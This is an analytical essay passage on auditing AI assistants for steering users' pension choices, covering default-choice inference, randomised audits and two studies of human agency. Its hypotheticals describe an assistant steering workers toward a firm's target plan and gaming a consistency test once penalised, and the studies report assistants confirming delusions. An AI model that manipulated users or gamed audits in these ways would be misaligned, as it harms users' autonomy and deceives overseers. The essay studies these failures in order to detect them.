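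Goldin and Reck check their assumption by looking for any group of workers that joined a pension plan less often when enrolment was automatic. They used records from the company that Madrian and Shea studied, covering the periods before and after it introduced automatic enrolment, and found no such group among those they could distinguish by age, sex, race and pay. To catch a personalised assistant this way, the auditor would need to divide workers by the traits the assistant uses, which could be anything in its model of them.

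### The people who follow the page

At that company, 63 per cent of employees were consistent choosers, and 78 per cent of those wanted to join the plan. The method doesn't show what the other 37 per cent wanted. It does show that the page settled the outcome for them, which is enough for an auditor who only wants to know that. But whoever sets the default is in effect choosing for these employees, and would like to know what they prefer.

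Goldin and Reck give two estimates of how many people who follow the default would rather be in the plan. The figure is about 71 per cent if they want the same things as consistent colleagues of similar age, sex, race and pay, and 56 per cent if people follow the default when they have too little to gain from making an active choice. Both estimates use the same records, so the 15-point gap comes entirely from assumptions about why people follow the default.

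An experiment could do better by making some people less susceptible to the page. Suppose the workers choosing between plans A and B had to decide at once, and the auditor gives another random group a week. In that group, 70 per cent choose A when it is the default and 45 per cent choose A when B is the default. The share who would choose A on either page has risen from 40 to 45 per cent, and the share who would choose B on either page from 20 to 30 per cent. So of the workers whom the extra time made consistent, a third want A and two-thirds want B. This inference holds only if the extra week changes how workers choose without changing what they want, and if it makes nobody easier to steer. It also leaves 25 per cent who still follow the default.

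A worker who keeps the default hasn't necessarily let someone else decide, since the worker may take the ticked box as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that this explains much at the company they studied, because employees hired before automatic enrolment didn't move their contributions to the new default rate. The explanation is more plausible for an AI assistant, since people come to it for advice. The auditor would have to find out whether that advice depends on what suits each worker or on whatever the firm wants to sell, as in the changed-target test described earlier.

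### How steering can pass the test

An architect that designs the pages for its own test can make workers look consistent. Suppose the firm submits two pages that list the plans in different orders, but both omit the fact that the target's fees double after five years. If 85 workers in 100 choose the target whichever page they see, the calculation counts them as people who want it. Goldin and Reck say that their method fails when people make the same mistake under every presentation the observer sees.

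Leaving plans out has a similar effect. Suppose the employer offers 40 plans, but every page shows the same eight and puts the rest behind a link that hardly anyone notices. A worker who misses the link never chooses any of the other 32. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, applied mechanically, would rank the plans she did choose above all 32, as if she had considered and rejected them. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude her choices on these pages because she was wrong about which options she had, but someone would first have to discover that she never saw the link.

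The assistant may also have changed workers' minds long before the test. Suppose it has told them for a year that guaranteed incomes are for people who can't manage money. An auditor then randomly varies the default, order and wording of the options, and finds that 85 workers in 100 choose flexible withdrawals whichever version they see. He can conclude that the page's design doesn't determine their choice, but he can't rule out that the assistant did, because all the workers had the same year of conversations.

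Penalising an optimizer for failing the test pushes it towards such gaps. In the example with plans A and B, the default moved 40 workers in 100. Suppose the firm penalises the assistant for that difference, and the assistant responds by talking to each worker before she sees the page. Now 92 workers in 100 choose A when A is the default, and 90 choose A when B is the default. Only 2 in 100 follow the default and the other 98 count as consistent choosers, so the test detects almost no steering. Yet the assistant now decides the plan for more workers than before.

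### Randomised pages, second advisers and outside audits

Assigning the pages at random stops the architect from choosing one page for everybody and gives the auditor comparable groups. With 100 workers on each page, the 40-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, and with 10,000 on each, about 1 point. But randomising doesn't remove the pages' influence from the result. Goldin and Reck note that if the wording of a referendum affects votes, splitting voters evenly between two wordings pulls the result towards 50 per cent. In the example, an average of 60 per cent choose A across the two pages, while 67 per cent of the consistent choosers want it. If the workers were voting on whether to make A the company's only plan, and the proposal needed 65 per cent to pass, the two figures would give opposite results.

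A second adviser could reveal influence that changing the page would not. Goldin and Reck mention randomly assigned financial counselling as one way to learn more about what the followers want, though they didn't have the data to try it. The auditor could let a random half of the workers talk to an independent adviser after their session with the assistant and before they decide. If 90 per cent of the others take the target but only 55 per cent of those who see the adviser do, one conversation was evidently enough to undo the assistant's influence on many workers.

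That doesn't prove the new choices are the workers' own, since the second adviser may have steered them too. To check, the auditor could use three advisers from different firms. If 54, 55 and 57 per cent of their clients choose the target, the choice probably doesn't depend much on the adviser. If the figures are 20, 55 and 85 per cent, it depends heavily on which adviser the workers spoke to last. Agreement is weaker evidence if all three advisers run on the same language model, because they may leave out the same facts.

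An outside auditor who sets the presentations himself can deal with more of the problems. He can write the pages after the firm has fixed the assistant's design, include the plans the assistant normally leaves out, and run the comparison among ordinary users so that the assistant can't recognise a test. To detect slow changes in beliefs, he would have to assign new workers to different assistants, or to none, from their first day and compare their choices years later. Even then he can test only the presentations he thinks of, so workers who choose the same plan on all twenty of his pages might still choose differently on another page.

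### Scoring how assistants behave

Researchers have begun to measure directly whether AI assistants behave in ways that support human agency. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting in her environment. They picked six behaviours that they think support it and tested 25 language models on 500 simulated messages for each:

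| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a normal benefit such as money | 42 |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph with one false claim | 40 |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39 |
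| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, for example as a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33 |

The AI model GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and filtered out the weaker ones. Another model, o3, graded the replies by deducting points for listed faults. When a user asked for a major decision, for instance, the typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway.

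Models that did well on one behaviour often did badly on another. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25 compared with 56 for Meta's. Small changes to the message could also affect scores. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 for asking clarifying questions, but almost any addition, such as a word limit, lowered its score. A firm could therefore change how its assistant performs by adding one line of instructions.

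People don't agree closely on what supports agency either. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the AI grader's agreement with the average human grade was 0.58. An individual's agreement with the average of the other people was only 0.32. The AI grader may be more consistent than a single person, but its standard could still be wrong.

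The benchmark also tests only the reply to a single message, so it can't measure influence that builds up over a conversation. A pension assistant could ask a worker three good questions, correct her mistake about tax, tell her that the decision is hers, and then list the option it wants her to choose first, with the most attractive description. It would score well on most of these behaviours. The tests of value manipulation use strange values to avoid triggering the models' safety rules, so they reveal little about an assistant that steers someone choosing between a guaranteed income and flexible withdrawals. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets to maximise.

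### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied everyday use of an AI assistant. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude assistant from one week in December 2025, and no person read them. They count someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

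A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot. This was the most common kind of severe potential, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

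In many of these conversations the users asked for the influence. Some had the assistant write whole exchanges with a romantic interest and specify when to send each message, and they apparently sent the texts as written. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deferring to someone as disempowering in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. Whether it disempowers a user depends on whether the result fits her values, and the transcript usually doesn't show that.

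They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent. Some people who had sent messages the assistant drafted later wrote things like "it wasn't me", but most of those who had acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, though they warn that this may only mean that nobody expressed regret in the same conversation. Regret is a poor signal of successful steering, because people who have come to want what the assistant steered them towards have no reason to regret it.

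User approval is no better a test. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average conversation. An assistant trained to earn thumbs-up could therefore learn to produce such conversations. Their share of rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

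The classifications are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. The results cover only one company's product, and other assistants may behave differently.

The main gap for an auditor is that a transcript records only one version of events. Suppose a worker asks an assistant two questions about pensions and gets accurate answers that happen to favour the target plan. Nothing in that conversation would look disempowering, even if different accurate answers would have led her to another plan. To find out whether they would have, researchers would need to give similar people different versions of the assistant and compare their decisions. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomised trials of this general kind. Such trials would have to link each person's conversations over months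 with one another and with decisions made elsewhere, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately to protect users' privacy.
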